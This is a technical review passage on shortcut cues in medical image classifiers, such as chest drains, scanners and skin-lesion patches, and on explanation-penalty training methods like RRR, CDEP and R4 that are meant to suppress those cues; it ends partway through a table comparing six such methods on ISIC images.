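Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a classifier on 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them labeled as pneumothorax. They then tested it with pneumothorax images that all had drains, and again with the same number that had none. The students had tagged the drains in CheXpert, and the radiologist had tagged those in NIH-CXR14. The AUC was 0.847 with drains and 0.767 without on CheXpert, and 0.811 with drains and 0.655 without on NIH-CXR14.

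The gap was about twice as large at the held-out site. One possible reason is that a drain looks much the same in any hospital, while the fainter signs of a collapsed lung may be harder to recognize in unfamiliar images. If so, drains would make a classifier seem to work better at new hospitals than it does. More training data did not solve the problem. The gaps were 0.104 and 0.171 with 4,000 training images, and not much smaller with six times as many.

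Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues set out to check an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, which found a similar pattern within the NIH collection. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with chest drains and 0.77 for those without.

Drains may not explain the whole difference. Doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, so a classifier that ignored drains might also do better on images with drains. A more direct test would check whether the classifier raises false alarms on images of patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. None of the test sets that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used contained such images.

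### Hip fractures, scanners and priority orders

Shortcut cues also occur outside chest imaging. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied 23,557 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai health system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They tested whether a network could use the same images to predict 19 other variables, including the patient's age, recent falls, the scanner and the date.

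The network predicted all of them better than chance. It separated the most common scanner models perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted less accurately whether a doctor had ordered the image as a priority (AUC 0.79). Its AUC for fractures was 0.78. A model that used only the hospital variables reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The team then made the test progressively harder to pass by indirect means. They kept the same 207 fracture images but changed which images without fractures they compared them with:

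- With a random selection, the AUC was 0.77.
- When they matched the patients on age and sex, it was 0.76.
- When they also matched them on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it fell to 0.67.
- When they added the scanner and the other hospital variables, it was 0.52, no better than guessing.

Matching on age and sex alone, which are often the only details that come with public datasets, would have missed the problem entirely.

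However, the network had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like. Badgeley and colleagues took a network that others had trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output for each radiograph to ten numbers, and trained only a final layer on those numbers. The model of scanner used was the best predictor of eight of the ten. They also shrank every radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels, which could erase a fine crack. A network with better access to the visible signs of a fracture might have relied on them more.

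Gale and colleagues, in Adelaide, built another classifier, which first located the hip joint and then examined that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the matching test to its results, the AUC stayed at 0.99. Cropping to the joint may have helped by removing anything at the edge of the film. This comparison cannot establish how much it helped, because the Adelaide data also had weaker links between fractures and the hospital variables, and fewer recorded variables to match on.

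Badgeley and colleagues point out that a cue can cause problems even when it predicts the disease correctly. A doctor who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the classifier's score as separate evidence, although the score partly reflects the same fall. In a simulation where the classifier worked as well as usual, combining its image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave a slightly lower AUC (0.84) than training one model on both together (0.86).

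### Cues that nobody can outline

Hospital tokens, chest drains and pacemakers are localized cues. Each occupies a definite part of the image, so an annotator can draw a mask around it. Scanner processing, brightness, the view (the direction of the beam) and the patient's position are diffuse cues. They affect pixels everywhere, so a mask for any of them would cover the whole image, including the lungs.

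An attribution map can make a diffuse cue look localized. For example, the maps in the COVID-19 study highlighted the shoulders, which an annotator could outline. But changing a patient's position also moves the lungs, heart and diaphragm, so a network trained not to use the shoulders could get the same information about position from any of them.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, tested the effect of removing most localized cues. Software found the lungs in each radiograph without a radiologist's outlines, and the team cropped the image to a box around them, which removed most of the letters, dates and arrows near the edges. They then trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using German images of COVID-19 and NIH images of other pneumonia.

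On new images from the same two sources, the AUC was 1.00, but this test had only 30 images. On images from other sources it was 0.38, which is worse than guessing. When both classes came from the same Spanish region, the AUC was 0.96 on sources used in training and 0.63 on other sources. Cropping had clearly not removed every cue that distinguished the sources, and patient age may be one that remained. Ben Ahmed and colleagues note that some other COVID-19 studies took their comparison images from children aged one to five, so a network could have separated the classes by rib cage size.

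Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for two diffuse cues, contrast and sharpness. Both depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's processing. They altered the contrast or sharpness of half of 46,894 normal chest radiographs and trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. Because none of the images showed disease, the networks could learn only the alteration.

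A contrast or sharpness detector can separate COVID-19-positive from COVID-19-negative patients only if that property differs between the two groups. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detector reached an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

The team also trained COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on images from Henry Ford Health, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The table gives the classifiers' AUCs.

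| Training images | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the better internal results did worse on external data. Contrast and sharpness may not explain all of the COVIDx classifier's failure, since the collection may contain other cues, including markers. The Henry Ford result shows that careful patient selection can produce a classifier that performs well on data from other sources without anyone drawing masks.

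Newer network designs can probably detect these cues too. Zech, DeGrave and Jiménez-Sánchez and their colleagues all used DenseNet-121, a CNN design from 2017. Zhang and colleagues built their detectors with five designs, including a Swin Transformer from 2021 and a ConvNeXt from 2022, and all five identified the altered images perfectly. Synthetic training images could also introduce a diffuse cue. When Zhang and colleagues compared real normal radiographs with ones from an image generator called RoentGen, their contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, which means it separated the two groups almost completely, as an AUC of 0.95 would, but in reverse order.

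### Classifiers that held up elsewhere

Not every chest classifier fails at a new hospital. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) took eight models that different groups had entered in the CheXpert competition, which uses Stanford images, and ran them unchanged on 420 NIH radiographs. They compared the models with radiologists on five findings: fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), fluid in the lungs (edema), partial collapse (atelectasis), consolidation and an enlarged heart.

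None of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists, and five did significantly better on average. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The models averaged 0.578 on the NIH images and the radiologists 0.537. On the Stanford images the averages were nearly equal, at 0.570 for the models and 0.568 for the radiologists.

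For an enlarged heart, both the models and the radiologists scored lower at the NIH than at Stanford. The models' score fell from 0.643 to 0.517 and the radiologists' from 0.566 to 0.492, so the NIH images were probably harder to judge or had less reliable labels. The models' drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they transferred badly. Zech and colleagues had no radiologist scores for comparison, and some of the losses they measured could have the same explanation.

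Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that their models did better than earlier ones because public datasets had become larger and better. The CheXpert training images also came from one institution, which may have helped because the models had no differences between hospitals to exploit. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zech and colleagues' single-hospital networks still lost accuracy when moved between the NIH and Mount Sinai.

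*CheXternal* measured performance and did not test for particular cues. The five conditions it covered do not include pneumothorax, where the obvious concern is that a model detects chest drains instead of the condition itself. A cue common to Stanford and the NIH would also have helped the models at both. The results are good evidence that a chest classifier can remain useful at a second hospital, but much weaker evidence that it does so without relying on irrelevant cues.

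*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports similar AUCs on later patients from the training institution (0.82) and on three outside collections (0.79 to 0.82), even though the mix of scanner manufacturers was entirely different. At the fixed threshold used in the study, however, the classifier detected only 45% to 52% of the infected patients.

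*NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for neural networks, reports a different kind of failure in a pneumonia classifier trained on images of children in Guangzhou. The classifier was 97.9% accurate on that collection but 79.5% accurate on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, where it detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but also flagged about 41% of the normal images. Its AUC there was still 0.949, so a new threshold might recover much of the lost accuracy, as with surgical ink on moles.

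## How does a penalty turn a marked region into a training signal?

Training changes a network only through its loss, so a mask does nothing until it becomes part of the loss. Rieger and colleagues write the general form as:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is usually the cross-entropy. The explanation loss measures how much the network's use of each region differs from what the mask allows, which is zero for a colored patch. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum of the two losses, so the fit to the labels can get slightly worse if the network's use of the patch falls enough. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss.

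### Choosing λ

The masks have no effect when λ is zero. When λ is very large, the labels hardly matter, and the easiest way to avoid using the patch is to ignore the whole image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that a network trained with such a large λ did no better than random guessing.

Developers usually choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation images. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail when the validation images contain the same misleading cue. On a random validation sample from the ISIC set, a network that ignores the patches would score lower, so this method would tend to pick too small a λ. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size. Accuracy was highest there in their test, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

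The same λ can be strong in one method and negligible in another, because their explanation losses measure different quantities in different units. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments, while Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000.

### Penalizing gradients: RRR and GradMask

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. RRR, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, treats these gradients as an attribution map and penalizes them on the pixels that the mask marks as irrelevant. For one image and two possible labels, the explanation loss is:

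RRR loss = Σᵢ [mᵢ × ∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂xᵢ]²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and mᵢ is 1 if the mask marks that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The predicted probabilities of the two labels are p₀ and p₁. An image without a mask has m = 0 everywhere and adds nothing to this loss, so developers don't have to mark every image. The full training loss also includes weight decay, a term that keeps the network's weights small.

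Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in the relevant region instead. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small when the network classifies an image confidently.

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) uses log probabilities because they worked best in practice, and a short calculation suggests why. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of "malignant", and let z be the network's score for "malignant" minus its score for "benign". The gradient of p₁ is p₁(1 − p₁) times the gradient of z. At p₁ = 0.99, that is only about 1% of the gradient of z, so penalizing it would barely affect confident predictions. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is 1 − 2p₁ times the gradient of z, which is 98% of its size at p₁ = 0.99. However, this factor is zero at p₁ = 0.5, so with two labels RRR puts no penalty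 on an image with that prediction, however strongly the marked patch affects z.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on toy images of 5 by 5 pixels in which two rules predicted the label equally well. One rule depended on whether the four corners had the same color, and the other on whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners for the penalty, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the set, but only 50 when every training batch included marked examples.

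Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, start from an outline of the lesion, so their penalty covers everything outside it:

GradMask loss = ‖(1 − s) × ∂|y₁ − y₀|/∂x‖₂

The mask s is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and y₁ and y₀ are the network's outputs for the diseased and healthy labels. ‖ ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. A simpler version uses the gradient of y₁ alone. Simpson and colleagues prefer the difference between the outputs because a pixel that raises both equally doesn't help the network tell the labels apart. If the outputs are the scores before conversion to probabilities, the gradient of the difference also lacks the factor that makes the RRR penalty zero at a predicted probability of 0.5.

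Tests of the method used four small sets of medical scans, with 64 or 128 training samples each, and the outlines supplied with them. Mean AUC rose by 0.007 to 0.027 on three sets and fell by 0.028 on the fourth, which contained brain tumor scans. These changes are about the same size as the variation between training runs.

### Comparing the full image with a masked one

ActDiff (short for activation difference) doesn't use gradients with respect to pixels. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, pass each training image through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the relevant region scrambled. The penalty is the distance between the two internal representations, the lists of numbers that a chosen layer produces:

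ActDiff loss = ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

In this formula, o(x) is the output of the chosen layer before its activation function. If the representation is the same with and without the background, the later layers cannot use the background.

Viviano and colleagues scramble the background by shuffling its pixels into a new random order each time. This destroys shapes such as letters and rulers but leaves the mix of pixel values unchanged. A plain black or gray background would have introduced its own consistent artifact, much as the single-color backgrounds did in the early version of CAMEO. However, a diffuse cue such as overall brightness is the same in both versions of the image, so the penalty does not discourage the network from using it.

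An alternative to a penalty is to train only on masked images. Viviano and colleagues included this as a control, and it worked on their synthetic data. Ross and colleagues argue against removing the marked pixels because annotators can make mistakes. With a penalty, the network can still use a pixel wrongly marked as irrelevant if it is informative enough. Training only on masked images also leaves out the ordinary backgrounds that the network will later have to process.

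The synthetic data tested how well each method could be trained to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, a small box was always in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. The test images had the corners swapped. Software drew both the images and the outlines of the crosses. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box, so it ranked the test images in exactly the wrong order (AUC 0). ActDiff learned to count the crosses. RRR and GradMask stopped the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

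### Splitting the output in two

Contextual decomposition estimates how much of a network's output came from a marked region. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, adapted it from text models to image networks. The method splits each value in the network into beta (β), the part due to the marked region, and gamma (γ), the remainder, and carries both forward. The two must add up to the ordinary value at every layer.

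At the start, β is the image with zeros outside the marked region, and γ is the image with zeros inside it. Each kind of layer then updates the pair by its own rule.

**Linear layers**, including convolutional ones, multiply their inputs by weights W and add a constant b, called the bias. The multiplication splits exactly, because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The bias belongs to neither part, so Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the sizes of the two results:

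new β = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

new γ = Wγ + b × |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If the marked region contributes 2, the rest contributes 1 and the bias is 3, then β receives 2 of the bias and γ receives 1. This makes β 4 and γ 2, which add up to the layer's output of 6.

**A ReLU** replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It does not split exactly, because ReLU(β + γ) is not generally equal to ReLU(β) + ReLU(γ). The rule first applies the ReLU to β alone and then gives γ whatever is needed to make up the true total:

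new β = ReLU(β)

new γ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Max-pooling layers keep the largest value in each small neighborhood, so the rule keeps the β and γ from the position of that value.

At the last layer, β estimates the region's contribution to the score for each label. CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, penalizes the gap between this contribution and a target:

CDEP loss = Σ |β − target|

The sum runs over the labels, the marked regions and the training images. The target for a colored patch is zero. Rieger and colleagues convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax function before comparing them with the targets.

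CDEP can penalize groups of pixels differently from single ones. Rieger and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits colored by class, with the colors reversed in the test images. Because a single pixel carries color but shape needs several pixels together, they penalized the contributions of randomly chosen single pixels, which required no hand-drawn masks. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while RRR left it at 0.2%. That is still poor for such an easy task, but the difference between the two methods shows that the choice of attribution method can matter a great deal.

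### One unit under both methods

A single unit can show how the two kinds of penalty differ. Suppose it computes ReLU(2 × patch + 1 × lesion), where "patch" and "lesion" are numbers that summarize each region. The table shows this unit on two images, then a second unit on which the patch has the opposite effect.

| Unit | Patch | Lesion | Output | Gradient for patch | β (patch) | γ (rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
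| ReLU(2 × patch + lesion) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(2 × patch + lesion) | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| ReLU(−2 × patch + lesion) | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

When patch and lesion are both 1, the gradient and the decomposition give consistent results. The sum inside the ReLU is 3. A small increase in the patch value would raise the output twice as fast as an equal increase in the lesion value, and the decomposition attributes 2 of the 3 to the patch.

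When the lesion value is −3, the sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. A slight change to the patch doesn't change that output, so the gradient is 0. The decomposition still assigns 2 to the patch, because ReLU(2) = 2, and assigns 0 − 2 = −2 to the rest.

The zero gradient is correct for this image, since removing the patch would leave the output at 0. But a penalty on a zero gradient has no effect on the patch's weight of 2, whereas a penalty on β pushes that weight toward zero. The weight matters in other images. If the lesion value is −1, for example, the same unit outputs 1 with the patch and 0 without it.

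The third row shows the opposite problem. The patch lowers the output from 3 to 1, which the gradient of −2 reflects, but the decomposition sets β to ReLU(−2) = 0, so CDEP assigns the patch no contribution. This could matter for colored patches, which are evidence against malignancy in the ISIC data and might act by suppressing units that respond to signs of cancer. CDEP still captures the effect if a unit detects the patch and then lowers the malignancy score through the last layer, because no ReLU follows that layer and β stays negative.

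Singh and colleagues first used a different ReLU rule based on Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. That rule would give the patch 1 and the rest −1 in the second row, and would give the patch −1 in the third, revealing the suppression. They dropped it because, in large image networks, it produced unrealistically large scores for areas that should not have influenced the result. They chose the present rule for practical reasons, and β is an estimate that depends on it.

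### What each penalty costs to compute

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the output from the image, and one backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight. CDEP uses the same two passes. The rules for β and γ consist of multiplications, additions and ReLUs that can run during the forward pass, so the explanation loss is known by the end of it, and a single backward pass differentiates both parts of the total loss.

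RRR's explanation loss contains a gradient, so calculating it requires a backward pass. To update the weights, the software must then calculate how that gradient changes with each weight, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues say this more than doubles the memory needed, even for the simplest gradient-based methods.

The difference is greatest when developers update only the last layers of a pretrained network. CDEP's backward pass can stop at the frozen layers, while RRR's must continue through them to the pixels because RRR needs the gradient there.

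CDEP can take more time and memory than RRR, though. Rieger and colleagues tested both on a small network for handwritten digits. One pass through the training images took 4.7 seconds with no penalty, 11.2 with RRR and 17.1 with CDEP. CDEP also used the most memory, at 0.068 gigabytes compared with 0.046 for RRR. Its advantage therefore depends on the size of the network and how much of it is frozen.

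### What happens between the training images

A gradient describes a function only very close to one point. Heo and colleagues object that a network can therefore satisfy a gradient penalty at every training image and still respond to the shortcut cue.

A gradient penalty can be zero even when a patch alone decides the network's answer. Suppose the patch fades in as s goes from 0 (no patch) to 1 (full patch), and the network's output is 3s² − 2s³. The slope, 6s − 6s², is zero at both ends, so a gradient penalty at s = 0 and s = 1 is also zero, even though the output goes from 0 to 1. All of the change happens at intermediate values of s, where the training set has no images.

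One way to prevent this is to limit how sharply the function can bend. If its slope can change by at most M for each unit of s, and the slope is zero at both ends, the output can change by at most M/4 between them. The patch therefore has little effect on the output when M is small. However, developers cannot normally set M for the patch alone, because weight decay smooths the network's response to everything, including the lesion.

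Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, statistical models that fit smooth functions to data. A setting called the length scale controls how quickly the function can vary. In their first theorem, the slope along the irrelevant feature is exactly zero at every training point, but the output still changes when that feature changes. The lower bound on this change shrinks only as a longer length scale makes the functions smoother. A gradient penalty therefore protects reliably away from the training points only when combined with strong smoothing.

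The second theorem concerns training that directly covers changed versions of the irrelevant feature. It limits how much the output can change, based partly on smoothness and partly on the largest gap, measured along the irrelevant feature, between any possible input and the nearest one covered in training. Better coverage shrinks that gap, so the model can become insensitive to the cue without becoming less sensitive to the lesion.

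These theorems explain a mechanism but don't predict how a particular medical classifier will behave. They concern inputs with just two features, and the proof of the first relies on approximations. Heo and colleagues also analyze a small ReLU network, where the problem comes from units that are off at a training image but switch on at nearby inputs. The second row of the table above shows such a unit. Its gradient is zero at a patch value of 1, but the output becomes 1 if the patch value rises to 2.

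They then fitted a three-layer network to points on a plane, with vertical position as the irrelevant feature, so the ideal boundary between the classes would be vertical. With a gradient penalty and no smoothing, the boundary was nearly vertical at the training points but curved between them, and strong smoothing straightened it.

The argument applies less clearly to the other penalties. Heo and colleagues suggest that their first theorem may extend to attribution methods that are linear operations on the network's function, but contextual decomposition is not such a method. ActDiff compares two images that can be far apart, so it could detect the change between s = 0 and s = 1 if scrambling removes the patch's appearance.

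Weight decay also makes it harder to tell what the masks contribute. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept weight decay fixed and gradually removed masks from the training data. For every method that used weight decay, worst-group accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that in much of the earlier work, weight decay may have done more than the masks to reduce the use of shortcut cues, or that the masks worked only in combination with it. To credit an improvement to the masks, a researcher would need to compare networks with the same weight decay, or at least tune weight decay separately for the network without masks.

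### Training on altered versions of the masked pixels

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the masked pixels during training and require the network to give the right answer anyway. Their loss is:

total loss = loss(x) + α × the largest loss(x + ε × m), for any ε with no entry larger than κ

The mask m confines the changes ε to irrelevant pixels. The number κ limits the size of each change, and α plays the role of λ. The term is small only if the network still gives the correct label a high probability under the worst allowed change. The method requires no attribution map.

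Finding the worst change exactly is usually impractical, so they tried three approximations:

- *Random noise* adds random values to the masked pixels and averages the loss over several samples. It is simple but may never come near the worst case.
- *Projected gradient descent* starts from the original image and repeatedly moves the masked pixels in the direction that increases the loss. It finds harder cases but cannot guarantee that it has found the hardest.
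- *Interval bound propagation* calculates a range for every unit that is certain to contain all its possible values. If the patch value can be anywhere from 0 to 2 and the lesion value is 1, the first unit in the table has an output between 1 and 5. The method then trains on the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others.

Interval bounds provide a guarantee, but the ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through more layers. Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers, and modern image classifiers have many more.

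In the experiment with points on a plane, interval bounds gave a nearly vertical boundary without smoothing. That example had only one irrelevant feature, and the approach becomes harder when there are many.

Heo and colleagues show why with a simple prediction task. In the training data, each of D irrelevant features equals the answer exactly, while one relevant feature equals the answer plus some noise. Training adds separate random noise to every irrelevant feature. If this added noise has K times the variance of the relevant feature's noise, a linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D).

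With K = 10 and one irrelevant feature, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.91. With ten irrelevant features, its weight is 0.50, and with 4,480, the number of pixels in the ruler described earlier, it is about 0.002. Separate noise on each pixel mostly cancels out when the network averages over many pixels, so it barely hides the color of a large patch. This calculation applies to random noise. A worst-case search could change all the pixels in the same direction, but the search also gets harder as the region grows.

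Heo and colleagues added the RRR gradient penalty to the perturbation loss. They tested it on handwritten digits, each placed beside a block of the same size that revealed the label in training but not in testing. Software generated the blocks, so the masks marked them exactly. Average accuracy was 72.5% with the gradient penalty alone. The two perturbation methods, projected gradient descent and interval bounds, reached 67.6% and 68.1% on their own. Adding the gradient penalty to either one raised accuracy to 96.9%.

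They measured the gradients to find out why. With RRR alone, the gradients on the irrelevant half were tiny, at 0.0023, but still about a quarter as large as those on the digit. The penalty had reduced the network's sensitivity to everything, including the useful signal. With interval bounds alone, the gradients on the irrelevant half were only about 5% as large as those on the digit, but they were much larger in absolute terms, at 6.7, which left the network too sensitive to the cue.

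### Penalizing the worst gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the perturbation method, combined the two ideas in a single term. They call it R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

total loss = loss(x) + λ × the largest ‖m × ∇f(x + m × ξ)‖₂, for any ξ of size at most ε

∇f is the gradient of the network's output f with respect to the pixels. RRR measures this gradient only at the training image. R4 penalizes the largest gradient on the masked pixels across all images that can be made by changing those pixels by up to ε. In the fading-patch example, the slope is zero at s = 1 but reaches 1.5 at s = 0.5. R4 would penalize that slope if ε is at least 0.5.

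If this gradient never exceeds d anywhere in the neighborhood, changing the masked pixels by ε can alter the output by at most d × ε. Ghitu and colleagues reach a similar but looser limit by assuming that a bound on the gradient also bounds the curvature, which is not true in general. The d × ε limit requires neither this assumption nor any smoothing of the lesion region.

They also argue that R4 should work better than Heo and colleagues' combined loss, which still measures gradients only at the training images. The theoretical case is not decisive, because the perturbation part of the combined loss already covers the neighborhood around each image. But that part only requires correct answers, and a network can answer correctly throughout the neighborhood while the patch still changes its confidence.

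The largest gradient is as hard to find as the largest loss, and the three approximations are similar. Rand-R4 samples random changes and Adv-R4 searches step by step, so both can miss the worst case. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds, which always overestimate it.

Ghitu and colleagues' formulas for these approximations do not quite match the objective. They measure how much the gradient changes within the neighborhood instead of how large it is. As written, they would give zero for a network whose output rose in exact proportion to the patch, even though such a network would depend heavily on the patch.

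Ghitu and colleagues compared the methods on digits with a small gray square in one corner, whose shade revealed the label during training. The masks were again exact. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% without a penalty, 85.4% with RRR, and 88.1% with RRR and interval bounds combined. It reached 88.9% with Rand-R4, 89.5% with Adv-R4, and 94.7% with Cert-R4. The network had only one hidden layer, which suits interval bounds. On a larger network, they report results for Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 but not for Cert-R4.

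They also deliberately distorted the masks on images with artificial patches. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because the penalty then also fell on useful pixels. Moving the masks also reduced accuracy, while shrinking them had very little effect. An annotator who is unsure where a ruler or patch ends should therefore probably draw the outline inside its edge. For a lesion outline used with GradMask or ActDiff, it is probably better to draw outside the edge, because a tight outline enlarges the region that the network must ignore.

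None of these refinements helps with a cue that the masks leave out, such as the rulers that Rieger and colleagues' penalized network still used. When the masks cover only the patches, relying on a ruler adds nothing to the explanation loss, so a network can lower its total loss by using the ruler instead of the patches. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut made it rely more on another.

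## Did penalizing the colored patches improve skin cancer classifiers?

In the first experiment on the colored patches, an explanation penalty improved AUC slightly, but dropping the images with patches worked almost as well. Later tests by other groups found either no gain in accuracy, or fewer false alarms but more missed cancers.

### The original experiment

Rieger and colleagues started with VGG16, a 2014 CNN pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They froze the early layers and trained only the fully connected layers at the end, so the penalty could change how the network weighted its visual features but not the features themselves. Software drew the patch masks using color rules, without dermatologists' annotations.

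An ordinary network's heat maps were often bright over the patches. With CDEP, which penalizes the estimated contribution of the masked region, the maps were mostly dark there. The effect seemed strongest for patches whose color differed greatly from light skin. Rieger and colleagues suggest that such patches are easier for the network to identify. The masks may also have been better for these patches, since the rules for drawing them relied on the same color difference.

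To find out whether the diagnoses had improved, the team tested the networks on images without patches. The AUCs, averaged over three training runs, were:

- 0.87 for the ordinary network
- 0.88 for a network trained without any of the patched images
- 0.89 for CDEP
- 0.75 for RRR, which penalizes gradients in the masked region

CDEP therefore ranked about two more pairs of images in every hundred correctly than the ordinary network did.

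The RRR figure is not a fair measure of the method. RRR needs so much memory that the team could process only 16 images at a time. They also reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.00001, a thousandth of their usual setting for these images. A network trained with such small steps may not have finished learning. A fair comparison would need an unpenalized network trained with the same settings, which the results do not include.

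### Dropping the patched images

Dropping the images with patches requires only tags. It shrinks the training set by almost half but keeps every cancer and more than four harmless lesions for each one. The network trained on this smaller set did slightly better than the one trained on all the images.

Dropping the images therefore accounts for half of the improvement over the ordinary network, and the masks add at most another 0.01. If the test set held 15% of the images, it would contain about 342 cancers, and the choice of test images alone would give each AUC a standard error of about 0.012. Differences between networks tested on the same images are more reliable than this suggests, because a hard image tends to lower every score, but a gap of 0.01 is still too small to establish that CDEP is better than dropping the images.

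The absolute AUCs also changed between publications. An earlier draft by Rieger and colleagues has lower AUCs. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) reports higher AUCs for the same task. Singh and Yu also co-wrote the original paper. The table gives the AUCs on images without patches.

| Publication | Ordinary | Patched images dropped | CDEP | RRR |
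|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Paper (2020) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Chapter (2021) | 0.93 | not reported | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The chapter does not explain what changed. The ordinary network's score rose by 0.06 from the paper to the chapter, three times as much as CDEP added in either, so some unexplained difference in training or testing mattered more than the penalty. But CDEP beat the ordinary network by 0.02 or 0.03 every time, which suggests that its small advantage was not due to chance in one set of training runs. The chapter gives no result for dropped images, so we can't tell whether the masks still added anything at the higher level of performance.

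### Patched lesions were easy even without the patch cue

The draft also reports AUCs for the whole test set, including benign images with patches: 0.92 for the ordinary network, 0.92 with the patched images dropped from training, and 0.93 with CDEP. About half of the benign images have patches, so each figure is roughly the average of the AUC against benign images without patches and the AUC against those with them. Doubling the overall AUC and subtracting the first of these gives the second, which for the network trained without patched images is about 2 × 0.92 − 0.86 = 0.98.

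That network could not have learned that patches indicate harmless lesions, yet it separated patched lesions from cancers almost perfectly. The patched images may differ in other ways, such as the scale difference that Heo and colleagues noticed, or an unfamiliar bright patch may happen to lower the malignancy score. Either way, good performance on patched images is weak evidence that a network has learned to rely on the patch.

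In both the draft and the chapter, each network has the same F1 score with and without the patched images, including the CDEP network, which was trained to ignore the patches. Because the patched images are benign, adding them can change F1 only by adding false alarms. The unchanged scores therefore mean that almost none of the networks' false alarms involved patched lesions.

### Six corrections and no gain in accuracy

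Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on about 21,000 ISIC images, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They also used a pretrained VGG16. Every method used batches of 16 images, so RRR did not have the handicap it had in the original experiment. They used existing masks of the patches and collected no new annotations from clinicians.

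Three of the methods are RRR, CDEP and a version of RRR that penalizes GradCAM, a coarse heat map computed from a CNN's later layers. The others are:

- **RBR** ("right for the better reasons") penalizes influence functions, which estimate how changes to a training image would affect the model.
- **HINT** rewards attribution on relevant regions instead of penalizing it on irrelevant ones.
- **CE** ("counterexamples") adds copies of the training images in which the marked pixels have been randomized.

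The team built two test sets with the same cancers. The benign images had no patches in one set and at least one patch in the other. They also measured how much of the patch area the GradCAM maps highlighted. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches on benign images | Patch area highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 93.0 | 35.2 |
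| RRR | 88.1 | 94.2 | 27.4 |
| RRR with GradCAM | 88.4 | 92.3 | 0.9 |
| RBR | 80.3 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 92.3 | 5.4 |
| HINT | 87.7 | 92.8 | 22.0 |
| CE | 87.5 | 92.6 | 36.6 |

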